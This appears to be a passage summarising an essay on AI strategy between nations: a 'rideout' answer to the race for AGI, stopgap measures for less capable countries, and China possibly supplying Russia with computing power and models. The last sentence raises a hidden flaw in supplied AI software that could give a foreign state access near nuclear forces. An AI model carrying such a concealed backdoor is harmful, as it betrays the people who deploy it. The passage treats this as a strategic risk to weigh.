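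The rideout strategy is a good answer to the claim that a country must be first to AGI or lose everything, but only for countries that can build advanced AI, since countering new weapons as they appear may require AI nearly as good as the attacker's. Other countries could use the low-technology measures to gain time and ask an ally for the rest. The essay suggests that China might supply Russia with computing power and advanced models. Russia would then have to decide how far to trust Chinese software near its nuclear forces, since a hidden flaw could give China the access that Russia was trying to deny the United States.
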